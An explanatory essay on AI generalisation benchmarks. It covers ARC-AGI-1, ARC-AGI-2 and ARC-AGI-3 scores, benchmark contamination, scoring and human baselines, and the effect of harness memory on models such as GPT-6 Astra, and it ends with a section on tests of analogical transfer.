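Chollet avoided automatic generation for this reason, and most of the 1,000 puzzles in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1) were designed by hand. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. Each pair has an input and the output that an unstated rule makes from it. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the output from scratch, including its height and width. Grids are up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. An answer earns credit only if every cell is right, and the current rules allow two attempts.

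In one of Chollet's examples, the input shows part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output, the line extends to the obstacle and bounces off in a new direction. Nobody tells the solver that the marks form a line, that the line moves, or that red things are solid. A person infers this from the example pairs and draws the bounce in the new grid. The puzzles draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, which developmental psychologists attribute to young children: objects that persist and collide, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. They avoid words and cultural symbols so that people and machines start with roughly the same prior knowledge.

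Chollet published 800 of the puzzles and kept 200 private. For several years, programs did badly on the puzzles. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20 per cent of the private test by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models became much larger over the same period but did not master the puzzles. According to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), even the newest models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they have to answer without reasoning first.

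Two techniques that operate during the test changed this in 2024. The first, test-time training, makes small adjustments to a model's parameters using the examples in the puzzle it is working on, and it raised the best competition score to 53.5 per cent. In the second, test-time reasoning, a model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can propose a rule, check it against the example pairs and revise it. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models made the breakthrough with this method in late 2024, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts o3's cost at $4,500 per puzzle. About a year later GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 for less than $12 a puzzle, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96 per cent.

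ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, keeping the format of the older puzzles but using rules that take several dependent steps. People need about five minutes for a puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for the older ones. Scores rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 84.6 per cent by February 2026, which Gemini 3 Deep Think reached at about $14 a puzzle. In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5 per cent, and OpenAI's own results table lists 95.0 per cent. Part of the improvement came from harnesses. *ARC Prize 2025* records that a harness by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 per cent by making the model refine its answers repeatedly, which also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

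ARC Prize describes both sets as fully solvable by people, but for ARC-AGI-2 this means only that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle solved it. The average participant scored 60 per cent, according to Vahdati and colleagues, and an average online worker solved 77 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The best systems now exceed these averages by a wide margin. In 2019 Chollet expected that a system that solved ARC at human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative and warned that unintelligent shortcuts might exist. ARC Prize still argues that the latest reasoning models fall short of AGI, because they reason well only in fields where they have extensive knowledge and where their answers could be checked automatically during training. If that is right, a high score on ARC's puzzles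 does not show the broad learning ability that Chollet expected.

### Gemini's colours and the problem of look-alikes

While testing Gemini 3, ARC Prize found a sign that the model was drawing on prior knowledge of its puzzles. The testers give a model each grid as rows of digits, and their instructions mention neither ARC-AGI nor the colours the digits stand for. Yet in its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses to display those digits. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

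This is strong evidence that Gemini already knew the format, but weaker evidence about its score. Anyone can download the public puzzles, and Chollet always assumed that test-takers would study the training set. Knowing the colours doesn't show that the model had seen any of the secret puzzles, or how many it would have solved without that familiarity. The secret puzzles could leak, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its maker's computers. ARC Prize therefore calls the set it uses to test commercial models "semi-private" and keeps another set for competitions.

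Even if the test puzzles stayed secret, developers could still train a model on puzzles of the same type. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to the correct ones. The improved model can then repeat the process until there are millions of puzzles. For the bouncing-line puzzle, the generated versions might vary the colours, the angle, the number of obstacles and what happens when two lines meet. A secret puzzle with a green line and two obstacles would then closely resemble puzzles in the training data, even though nobody had leaked it, and its generalisation difficulty by Chollet's measure would be near zero.

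ARC Prize believes that this has happened with both of its puzzle sets, whether or not the developers intended it, but it has not shown how much the practice raised any company's score. In one openly documented case, NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, used hundreds of thousands of generated examples and test-time training, and still solved only 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its model was small and the competition limited its computing power, so the result doesn't show what a large company could achieve with the same method. But it does suggest that generating look-alikes does not by itself make the puzzles easy.

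A defender of the high scores can also reply that learning a whole family of tasks is a kind of generalisation. A student who has worked through a thousand geometry problems and then solves an unfamiliar one in an exam has learnt geometry rather than memorised the answer. Similarly, every puzzle in the secret set has its own solution, which the model has to construct. Legg and Hutter's definition supports this reply because it disregards method, and a system that handles every member of a large family does succeed in many environments. ARC Prize itself accepts that reasoning models can adapt somewhat to tasks beyond their training.

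Chollet can accept that such a system generalises and still dispute how far it does so. We trust the geometry student because we expect her to learn trigonometry next without a thousand more examples of each kind of problem. If a system needs a new programme of generated practice for every family of problems, its developers are adapting it to each new field, and the system has only local generalisation. If practice in one family makes it learn the next one faster, the defender has the better case.

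Comparing scores on the two ARC sets does not clearly show whether systems are reasoning or relying on practice with similar puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues report that systems of every design did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they attribute this to a fundamental weakness in combining rules. However, people also find the newer puzzles harder, so any solver could be expected to do somewhat worse on them. The gap has since nearly closed for the best commercial models, which could be explained by either better reasoning or another year of practice on similar puzzles.

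### Checking for novelty

The most direct remedy is a secret set of problems that differ in kind from the public examples. Test designers have usually made the two sets alike on purpose, so that a score on one would predict a score on the other. ARC Prize now thinks that secret problems must fall outside the range of anything published, because developers can model practice problems on the public examples. It adopted this principle in ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grid puzzles with unfamiliar games. People who take the test to provide a human baseline should see the same limited public material as the machine.

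Fresh problems protect against leaks if the judge writes them after the developer has finished training the model and uses each one only once. Open research problems give stronger protection, since no one has an answer to leak. But a new puzzle can still resemble many in the training data, and writing good puzzles by hand is slow. Chollet suggested a "teacher" program that keeps inventing tasks at the limit of what a system can do. He preferred this to a fixed generator, which developers could reverse-engineer, and he wanted the teacher to draw on an outside source, such as the real world, so that its tasks would stay complex and new.

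Altered versions of known problems are cheaper and easier to interpret. Chollet proposed that after a developer trains a system on a game, an independent examiner should secretly design several variants in which the original's simplest winning strategy no longer works. The system's score would depend on how much practice it needs to reach a fixed standard in each variant. In Dota 2, for example, an examiner could give a program characters it has never played. A strong human player can use a new character well at the first attempt.

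An examiner can change a puzzle's appearance or its rule, and the two changes test different things. Recolouring and rotating the bouncing-line puzzle leaves the rule intact, so people should do about as well as before, and a system whose score falls sharply was probably relying on familiar appearances. A steady score proves less, because developers can foresee such changes and include recoloured puzzles in the training data. The examiner can therefore also change the rule, for example by letting the line pass through the red obstacle and turn blue on the other side, with new example pairs that show this. A system that still draws a bounce is repeating a familiar solution instead of following the new examples. Researchers use made-up alphabets in analogy puzzles for a similar purpose.

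ARC Prize has also tried to measure whether two tasks really differ. While designing the games for ARC-AGI-3, its developers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This is a practical test similar to Chollet's generalisation difficulty, which he also defines between two tasks, as the share of the second solution that the first does not supply.

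Suppose that the shortest solutions to two games are 400 lines each, or 800 lines together. The test rejects the pair only if a single program of 400 lines or fewer solves both, so that the solution to one game also solves the other with almost no extra code. If the games share 150 lines of logic, the combined program needs about 650 lines and the pair passes, although a player who has learnt one game already knows more than a third of the other. The threshold is even more lenient for games of unequal length. If the shortest solutions are 600 and 200 lines, a program for both can hardly be shorter than 600, so the pair passes even if the smaller game is just part of the larger one. The test therefore detects near-duplicates but misses much partial overlap. A stricter examiner could report the shared fraction for each pair and weight the results accordingly.

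Comparing test tasks with one another also doesn't show how similar they are to what the system has already practised, which matters most to a judge. To find out, the judge would need the developer's training tasks, including the generated ones, and would have to look for the one most similar to each test problem. Without those records, an outside judge can only make the problems as unlike published material as possible and observe how much help the system needs with them.

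## Testing how fast a system learns unfamiliar games

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Unlike an ARC puzzle, which gives the solver all the evidence at the start, it requires the solver to gather the evidence. Each test is a small video game without instructions, so the player must discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, divides this into four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning the moves that lead to it. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time, a measure ARC Prize calls action efficiency. It is a rough practical version of the experience term in Chollet's formula, since each move gives the player more experience of the game.

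### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The standing instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise explain only how to submit a move.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later levels add new rules that the player must combine with the earlier ones. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the game ls20, in which the player carries a symbol to a goal. The symbol must match a target, and the player can rotate or recolour it by touching markers. Moving uses energy, which the player can restore at refuelling stations, but each station works only once. One of their agents, running Anthropic's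 model Claude Opus 4.8, assumed that the stations refill. After its first wrong prediction, it carried on for 42 moves, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

Like the older puzzles, the games require only core knowledge, such as the behaviour of objects and simple geometry. They contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize publicly identifies each game only by a four-character code, because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

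The designers also made sure that luck would rarely be enough to beat a level. They ran random players for up to a million moves and required that they beat no level after the first. Their general limit was one random success in 10,000 attempts, but they allowed a higher rate on opening levels. For example, random play beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public and anyone can play them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and reserves the remaining 55, which are fully private, for its competition. The private games use a wider range of rules than the public ones.

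### How the score is calculated

For each level that a system completes, the score is

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)².

Each game's score is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the opening levels are easy and later ones require a fuller understanding of the rules. If a system cannot finish the last level of a five-level game, it misses the level that carries a third of the weight. The total score is the unweighted average over all games.

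| Level | Human moves | AI moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.5 out of a possible 15, so the system scores 36.7 per cent for the game. The score would be 7 out of 15 (46.7 per cent) if it did not square the ratios, and 10 out of 15 (66.7 per cent) if it gave full credit for every completed level. A reader therefore cannot tell from the 36.7 per cent alone whether the system finished few levels or finished many of them slowly.

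A system that needs fewer moves than the human baseline can score more than 100 per cent on a level, but the paper is inconsistent about the maximum. Its text gives 115 per cent, while its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132 per cent. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, cap the level score itself at 115 per cent. The average for a game also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the system in the example could not have scored more than 66.7 per cent, however well it played the first four levels.

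Because of the bonus, a system can get a perfect total without matching human efficiency on every level. A system that scored 1.15 on each of the first four levels would need only 0.7 on the fifth to reach 100 per cent for the game, so it could take about 20 per cent more moves than the human baseline on that level. Under the formula printed in the paper, it could take 68 per cent more.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. Finishing the level after that point would earn at most 4 per cent for it, which the foundation considers negligible. However, the model also cannot attempt the later levels, which carry more weight. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) relaxed the limits on moves and time for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced, and its score on the public games rose from 47.3 to 51.7 per cent. The effect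 of the limits is modest, but it lowers the scores of systems that start slowly and then improve.

Only moves made in the game itself count towards the score. A model can reason at length before each move, and simulate hundreds of possible moves if its harness allows it, without lowering its score.

### What "human level" means

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100 per cent solvable by humans. To establish this, it invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco and did not mention AI to them. ARC Prize's paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, although the foundation's separate account, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 458 participants. About ten people tried each game once, with a 30-minute cut-off. A game qualified if at least two people finished every level. The designers sent games that failed this test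 back for revision.

As with ARC-AGI-2, "100 per cent" is therefore a consequence of how ARC Prize selected the material, and it is compatible with most people failing. Suppose that only one adult in ten could finish a particular game. The chance that at least two of ten testers would finish it is

1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.26,

so about a quarter of such games would qualify at the first attempt.

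In the records that ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, ordinary people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

The move baseline also leaves out people who got stuck. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of moves among the players who completed it, using the higher of the middle two counts when the number of players is even. If all ten players complete the first level, the baseline is the sixth-lowest count. If only two complete the last level, the baseline is the higher of their two counts, which comes from one of the best two players out of ten. The standard is therefore more selective on the later levels, which have the most weight.

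At launch the baseline was even stricter, because it used the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed it in April 2026 after finding a level where an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the lowest number of moves. On the same day it raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent. Together the two changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of people and machines.

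The average participant's score is usually given as 48 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives this figure as an estimate for the average human tester, based on the official gameplay logs. OpenAI doesn't show the calculation, and it had an interest in a low human figure because it published the estimate in July while defending a model that had scored badly. The estimate is still plausible, because players finished 42 per cent of the public games, earned partial credit for levels completed in many others and lost some credit for slow play. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 read the human scores off the paper's graphs with help from the model Claude and got a range of 40 to 80 per cent.

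Momom2 also calls the comparison between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1 per cent "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to produce the result it wanted. This is a fair criticism of the headline, because the human figure is based on whether anyone in a group of ten can finish, while a model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people who succeeded. Correcting this does not close the gap that existed in March, when the best model scored 0.5 per cent and an average participant would have scored perhaps a hundred times as much. The mismatch matters more now that systems score between 30 and 100 per cent, because a system can do better than the average participant and still be well below "human level" in ARC Prize's sense.

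### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, at 0.50 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. The next models did not beat the top score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Rodionov (2026) recounts in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that the analysis of 160 games by these two models found several kinds of mistake. Sometimes a model noticed what one move did but did not fit it into a correct general rule. In other cases it mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished an early level without learning anything that helped on the next.

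Karten's *Continual Harness* reported that the record was still only 1.5 per cent by the end of June, held by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8 per cent, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

The foundation calls the first one the Standard harness. It gives every model the same simple interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes between moves. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses the model maker's own memory features. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and, when a conversation becomes too long, replaces the older part with a summary (compaction). ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at each of its six reasoning settings,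 which control how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
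| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the Adapter, Astra scored nearly as well at the lowest setting as at the highest. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences in the Adapter column may be due to chance. The 99.9 per cent is the best of six runs, and it is fairer to say that Astra scored between 97 and 100 per cent with the Adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, and no one has explained why.

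### Why memory makes such a difference

OpenAI had found the cause of Sol's low score in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of its past moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for about 40 grids of 4,096 cells each. Some single levels take people 50 moves, and by then the model no longer had the messages from the experiments in which it learnt the rules.

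When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced only a sixth as much text. This shows that much of Sol's failure came from forgetting. But Astra scored about 99 per cent on the semi-private games with the same two settings, which suggests that the model itself also improved greatly.

The way a game is displayed also matters. ARC Prize says that people and models received identical information, but people saw coloured pictures while the models received rows of numbers. When Han and colleagues gave Sol pictures and changed nothing else in the official set-up, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 47.3 per cent. They then added other features in stages. A continuous conversation with compaction, together with the looser limits described above, raised the score to 65.8 per cent, two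 files of notes to 70.1, the ability to look up any earlier picture to 94.1, and exact colour readings to 99.0. With all the other features in place, numbers worked about as well as pictures but used many more tokens, the units of text that models process. The display apparently matters much more when a model has poor access to what happened earlier in the game.

### Which score should count

ARC Prize's policy in March was that official scores would use no special harness, because "future AGI systems will not need task-specific external handholding". It supported this with an experiment on a harness that Duke University researchers had built, which let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. On a variant of the game tr87, the model scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0 per cent either way. ARC Prize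 concluded that specially built harnesses do well on games their makers have seen, but that this success does not carry over to unseen ones.

The two results give weak support to that conclusion. According to the paper, the researchers developed their harnesses on three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, without access to the rest of the public set. If so, tr87 and bp35 were both new to the makers of the Duke harness, which helped greatly with tr87 and not at all with bp35. The failure on bp35 is still informative because the game's early levels are not beyond an ordinary player. Few people finished it, but at least ten of the 14 who tried it cleared six or more of its nine levels. The experiment shows that a model can fail at one game only because it lacks memory, and at another because it lacks the ability.

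In September the foundation began reporting results from both harnesses, labelling each. This departs from its earlier rule that every model should have the same interface, but it is consistent with the rule's purpose, which was to exclude help designed for these games. The March paper predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside the companies' own products. Preserved reasoning and compaction are features of that kind, and OpenAI uses them in its own products and offers them to any developer.

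Supporters of the higher score can point out that the human players kept their memories between moves. A test that erased a person's thoughts after each move, and allowed only a short written note, would measure note-taking as much as learning. ARC Prize gave its human players no scratch pad, so they relied on their own memory. OpenAI trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, so removing those messages tests a model under conditions it wasn't trained for.

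The same fact also supports using the lower score, because an AGI should cope with a situation for which nobody prepared it. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness. This harness supplies all the information needed, provided the model recognises what it will need later and writes it down. Readers can inspect those notes, but even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Adapter preserves. A common interface also allows fair comparison between companies.

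The higher score seems to be better evidence of what Astra can do, because people use the model with its memory features and nothing in ARC Prize's description of the Adapter suggests that it contains knowledge of the games. The lower score shows that Astra is much less capable without a particular kind of memory. A judge who thinks a generally intelligent system must remain capable when its interface changes has good reason to count this against Astra. Even the 62.7 per cent exceeds OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, although that estimate comes from the public games and Astra's score comes from the semi-private ones.

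Models' scores are comparable only if the models played the same set of games with the same harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 for Sol and 30.2 for Opus 5, with a footnote saying that Astra had run with two changed settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

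The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* had made a similar error in July when it compared Sol's 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private games with the official harness. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7 per cent with the official harness, so it beat Sol even without extra memory.

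These figures also show that the public games are easier for AI systems. Opus 5 scored about ten points higher on them than on the semi-private games, and Sol, with the official harness, scored about five points higher. The March paper predicted this, but the foundation's current testing policy describes the public games as the harder set.

### Practice and leaks

Systems with elaborate harnesses now score at or near 100 per cent on the public games. Han and colleagues calculate that their harness raised Opus 5's score from 40.7 to 100 per cent, using 57 per cent fewer moves than the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues' harness, also called Schema, makes the model write its theory of the game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. The harness stops a plan as soon as a prediction fails. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 per cent with this harness,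 compared with 58.7 per cent in an ordinary programming harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a third system, Tycho, as scoring 100 per cent for $2,986.

These results are weak evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize showed why with a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves. Rodionov's system also cleared the public set with Sol, but he claims only that the public games are saturated, because Sol is newer than the games and he had no unseen games to test it on. His experiments do suggest that elaborate harnesses are becoming less necessary. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol completed every public level in 41 per cent fewer moves than the human baseline while recording its theory of the game in ordinary text, though it could still run code.

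Astra's scores are more convincing because ARC Prize obtained them on games that are not public. One remaining doubt is that the semi-private games may have leaked during earlier tests of commercial models. ARC Prize requires the companies it tests to keep no data. It also compares public and semi-private scores over time, and treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign of a leak. This check fails when a system scores nearly 100 per cent on both sets, because the gap then closes whether or not the games have leaked. A run on the fully private games would be better evidence.

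The second doubt is that the model may have practised on similar games. ARC Prize counts training on large numbers of generated look-alikes as a form of overfitting that its official scores should discount, but outsiders cannot see how a company trained its model. OpenAI says in a footnote that the two changed settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but it does not mention the training data there. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones, so training on look-alikes of the public games should help less than it did with the older puzzles.

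### Fewer moves at a higher price

Astra scored 98.6 per cent in the Adapter run at the highest reasoning setting. In that run, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra therefore needed less experience of each game than the typical person who succeeded at it.

ARC Prize found that once one of the best language models understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so most of the difference between models lies in whether they reach that understanding. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, because it thought that even an AI that solved a game would need much more exploration. Programs that try moves blindly do still need much more. The winner of a preview competition in 2025 learnt to predict which moves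 would change the picture, explored as widely as it could and scored 12.6 per cent.

Astra's notes partly show how it learns an unfamiliar game. It invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it to record positions, rules and unfinished plans. For example, the entry "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the player's location, what it is carrying and its direction. In a separate test with a harness that could run code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game, first to find routes, then to handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats that test as a measure of the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such tools.

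Comparing move counts probably favours the models somewhat. The participants earned $5 for each game they finished and had limited time, so they had a reason to try things quickly and little reason to save moves. A model can use as much computation before each move as its budget allows. If ARC Prize paid people to use as few moves as possible and gave them an hour per game, the human baseline might fall considerably. But the models had no information about how ARC Prize would score them either.

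Comparing costs gives a very different result. Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 a game across 55 games, and its best Adapter run cost about $342. Human players received a base payment of about $12.78 per attempted game. Since they finished only 42 per cent of their attempts at the public games, each finished game cost about $35, including the $5 bonus. Even with the cheaper harness, Astra cost about ten times as much as a person per finished game. All 12 of its runs also exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

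Whether the cost counts against Astra depends on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize's score doesn't include cost, just as Chollet's formula includes the information a system needs but leaves out computation. A company deciding whether to replace workers would care a great deal about cost. The price of a given score on the older ARC puzzles has also fallen quickly, so the present cost is poor evidence of a lasting limit.

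### What the games leave out

ARC Prize has said since the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It describes ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded in scope and format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals.

Testing Astra on unfamiliar games of another type can help show whether its skill extends beyond ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench, which appeared in August 2026, consists of text games with hidden rules. In one, the player asks whether various strings of characters satisfy a secret rule and then classifies new strings, losing a life for each mistake. At least one person solved every game at the first attempt. Zeng and colleagues ran Astra on the 21 public games with a basic harness, and it won 11 at medium reasoning effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. With the Schema harness, it won 19, 20 and 21 at the same effort levels. Since DiG-bench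 appeared only weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI had little opportunity to train the model on it. The results suggest that Astra can discover rules outside ARC-AGI-3, but less reliably, especially when it has less time to reason.

The grid games and Astra's results on them provide little evidence about how well a system learns when outcomes depend on chance. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and a single trial can establish a rule. If a key worked only 80 per cent of the time, a player could still see it work ten times in a row, with a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, and wrongly conclude that it always works. The player would have to decide how many times to test each rule, which ARC-AGI-3 never requires.

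The games are also short. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes. In MazeBench, another recent test, players can explore and collect gems over tens of thousands of moves, so they have to organise what they learn and use it much later. Astra reached the median of the 50 best human players on MazeBench with Schema, but did worse with Codex, OpenAI's own programming harness. Here too, how a system stores its discoveries greatly affects how capable it appears.

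Finally, the designer of each ARC-AGI-3 game fixed its winning condition in advance. The player must discover that goal, but never has to decide which goals are worth pursuing or whether an unexpected result is more interesting than the one it was looking for. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation, where the examiner may not know beforehand what a good answer looks like.

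## Testing analogical transfer

ARC-AGI-3 scores each game separately, so its results do not show whether a player who has learnt one game learns the next one faster. People often solve an unfamiliar problem by carrying over the relations that solved an older, different-looking one, which is called analogical transfer. For example, a plumber who finds a leak by closing one valve at a time can find an electrical fault by switching off one circuit at a time.

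### What an analogy carries over

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that an analogy matches relations and ignores surface features, a theory known as structure mapping. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, the electrons correspond to the planets because both circle something heavier. It does not matter that the sun's heat and colour have no counterpart in the atom. Gentner gave most weight to higher-order relations, which connect other relations. For example, the sun attracts a planet and the planet circles the sun, and a higher-order relation connects the two because the attraction causes the circling.

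Gentner and her colleagues tested the theory with stories, one set of which appears in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Lewis and Mitchell (2024). A mule called Julius suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to get some to check, but he cannot reach them and is disappointed. In one comparison story, a girl called Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but she cannot afford them and is disappointed. In the other, Cindy wants the records, finds them too expensive and consoles herself that they are probably boring. Both comparison stories have the same girl and records, but only the first matches Julius's story, because Cindy's low opinion of the records leads her to try to get them. In the second, she forms that opinion after she has failed.

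The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote the 2001 essay "Analogy as the Core of Cognition", thinks that even ordinary recognition depends on analogy, because we call a new object a chair by likening it to chairs we have seen. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) makes the narrower claim that, in people, tests of analogy are unusually good measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. That correlation may not hold for a machine that has practised on such tests.

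A system can show analogical ability at three levels:

- **Completing a given analogy.** The tester supplies both cases, and the system carries the relation from one to the other.
- **Finding a source case.** The system has met a useful case before, among many others, and must notice without a hint that it applies.
- **Learning across fields.** What the system has learnt in one field reduces the practice it needs in another.

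Nearly all the published results for AI systems concern completing a given analogy.

### The radiation problem

In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, but people rarely think of it unaided. So Gick and Holyoak first told participants a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so he sends small groups along different roads to arrive together.

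*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) gives the success rates. When the experimenters did not mention that the story might help, 35 to 43 per cent of participants solved the problem in one experiment. When participants were told to use the story, all of them solved it in a second experiment, and 76 per cent gave a complete or partial solution in a third. Because these were separate experiments, the difference in rates does not measure the exact effect of the hint. But most people could evidently use the story once they knew it was relevant, and fewer than half noticed its relevance on their own.

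Requiring an AGI to find such analogies every time would therefore set a standard that most adults fail. *Emergence is Overrated* compares this to setting the bar at Olympic heights. It also cites a 1991 study by Novick and Holyoak in which few people transferred a mathematical procedure to a new problem, even after hints about which numbers corresponded. A fair human baseline comes from people given the same earlier material and hints as the machine.

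Webb and colleagues tried the radiation problem on OpenAI's GPT-3. On its own, the model proposed injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After reading the general's story, it proposed the converging rays and could explain that the army corresponded to the rays and the general to the doctor. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, it proposed the injection again, but it gave the correct answer once prompted to consider the earlier stories. This resembles the human pattern, but the check was informal and did not produce a success rate. Repeating it with a current model would require a new problem, because the radiation problem is a textbook example.

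Another of their trials separates analogy from knowledge. In a problem designed for children, the solver hears a story about a genie who moves jewels between bottles, then has to move gumballs into a bowl that is out of reach. GPT-3 could match the parts of the story to the parts of the problem when asked, but its plans for moving the gumballs made no mechanical sense. A tester who marked only the plan would have wrongly concluded that the model failed to understand the analogy, when its weakness was in physical reasoning.

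### Letter strings and the altered alphabet

Hofstadter devised letter-string problems to test analogy with as little outside knowledge as possible. If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The answer ijd also follows a rule, "replace the last letter with d", so the official answer depends partly on what people find natural. In harder problems, the solver has to interpret the second string differently from the first. For example, if abcd becomes abce, then iijjkkll should become iijjkkmm, which requires treating each pair of letters as a unit.

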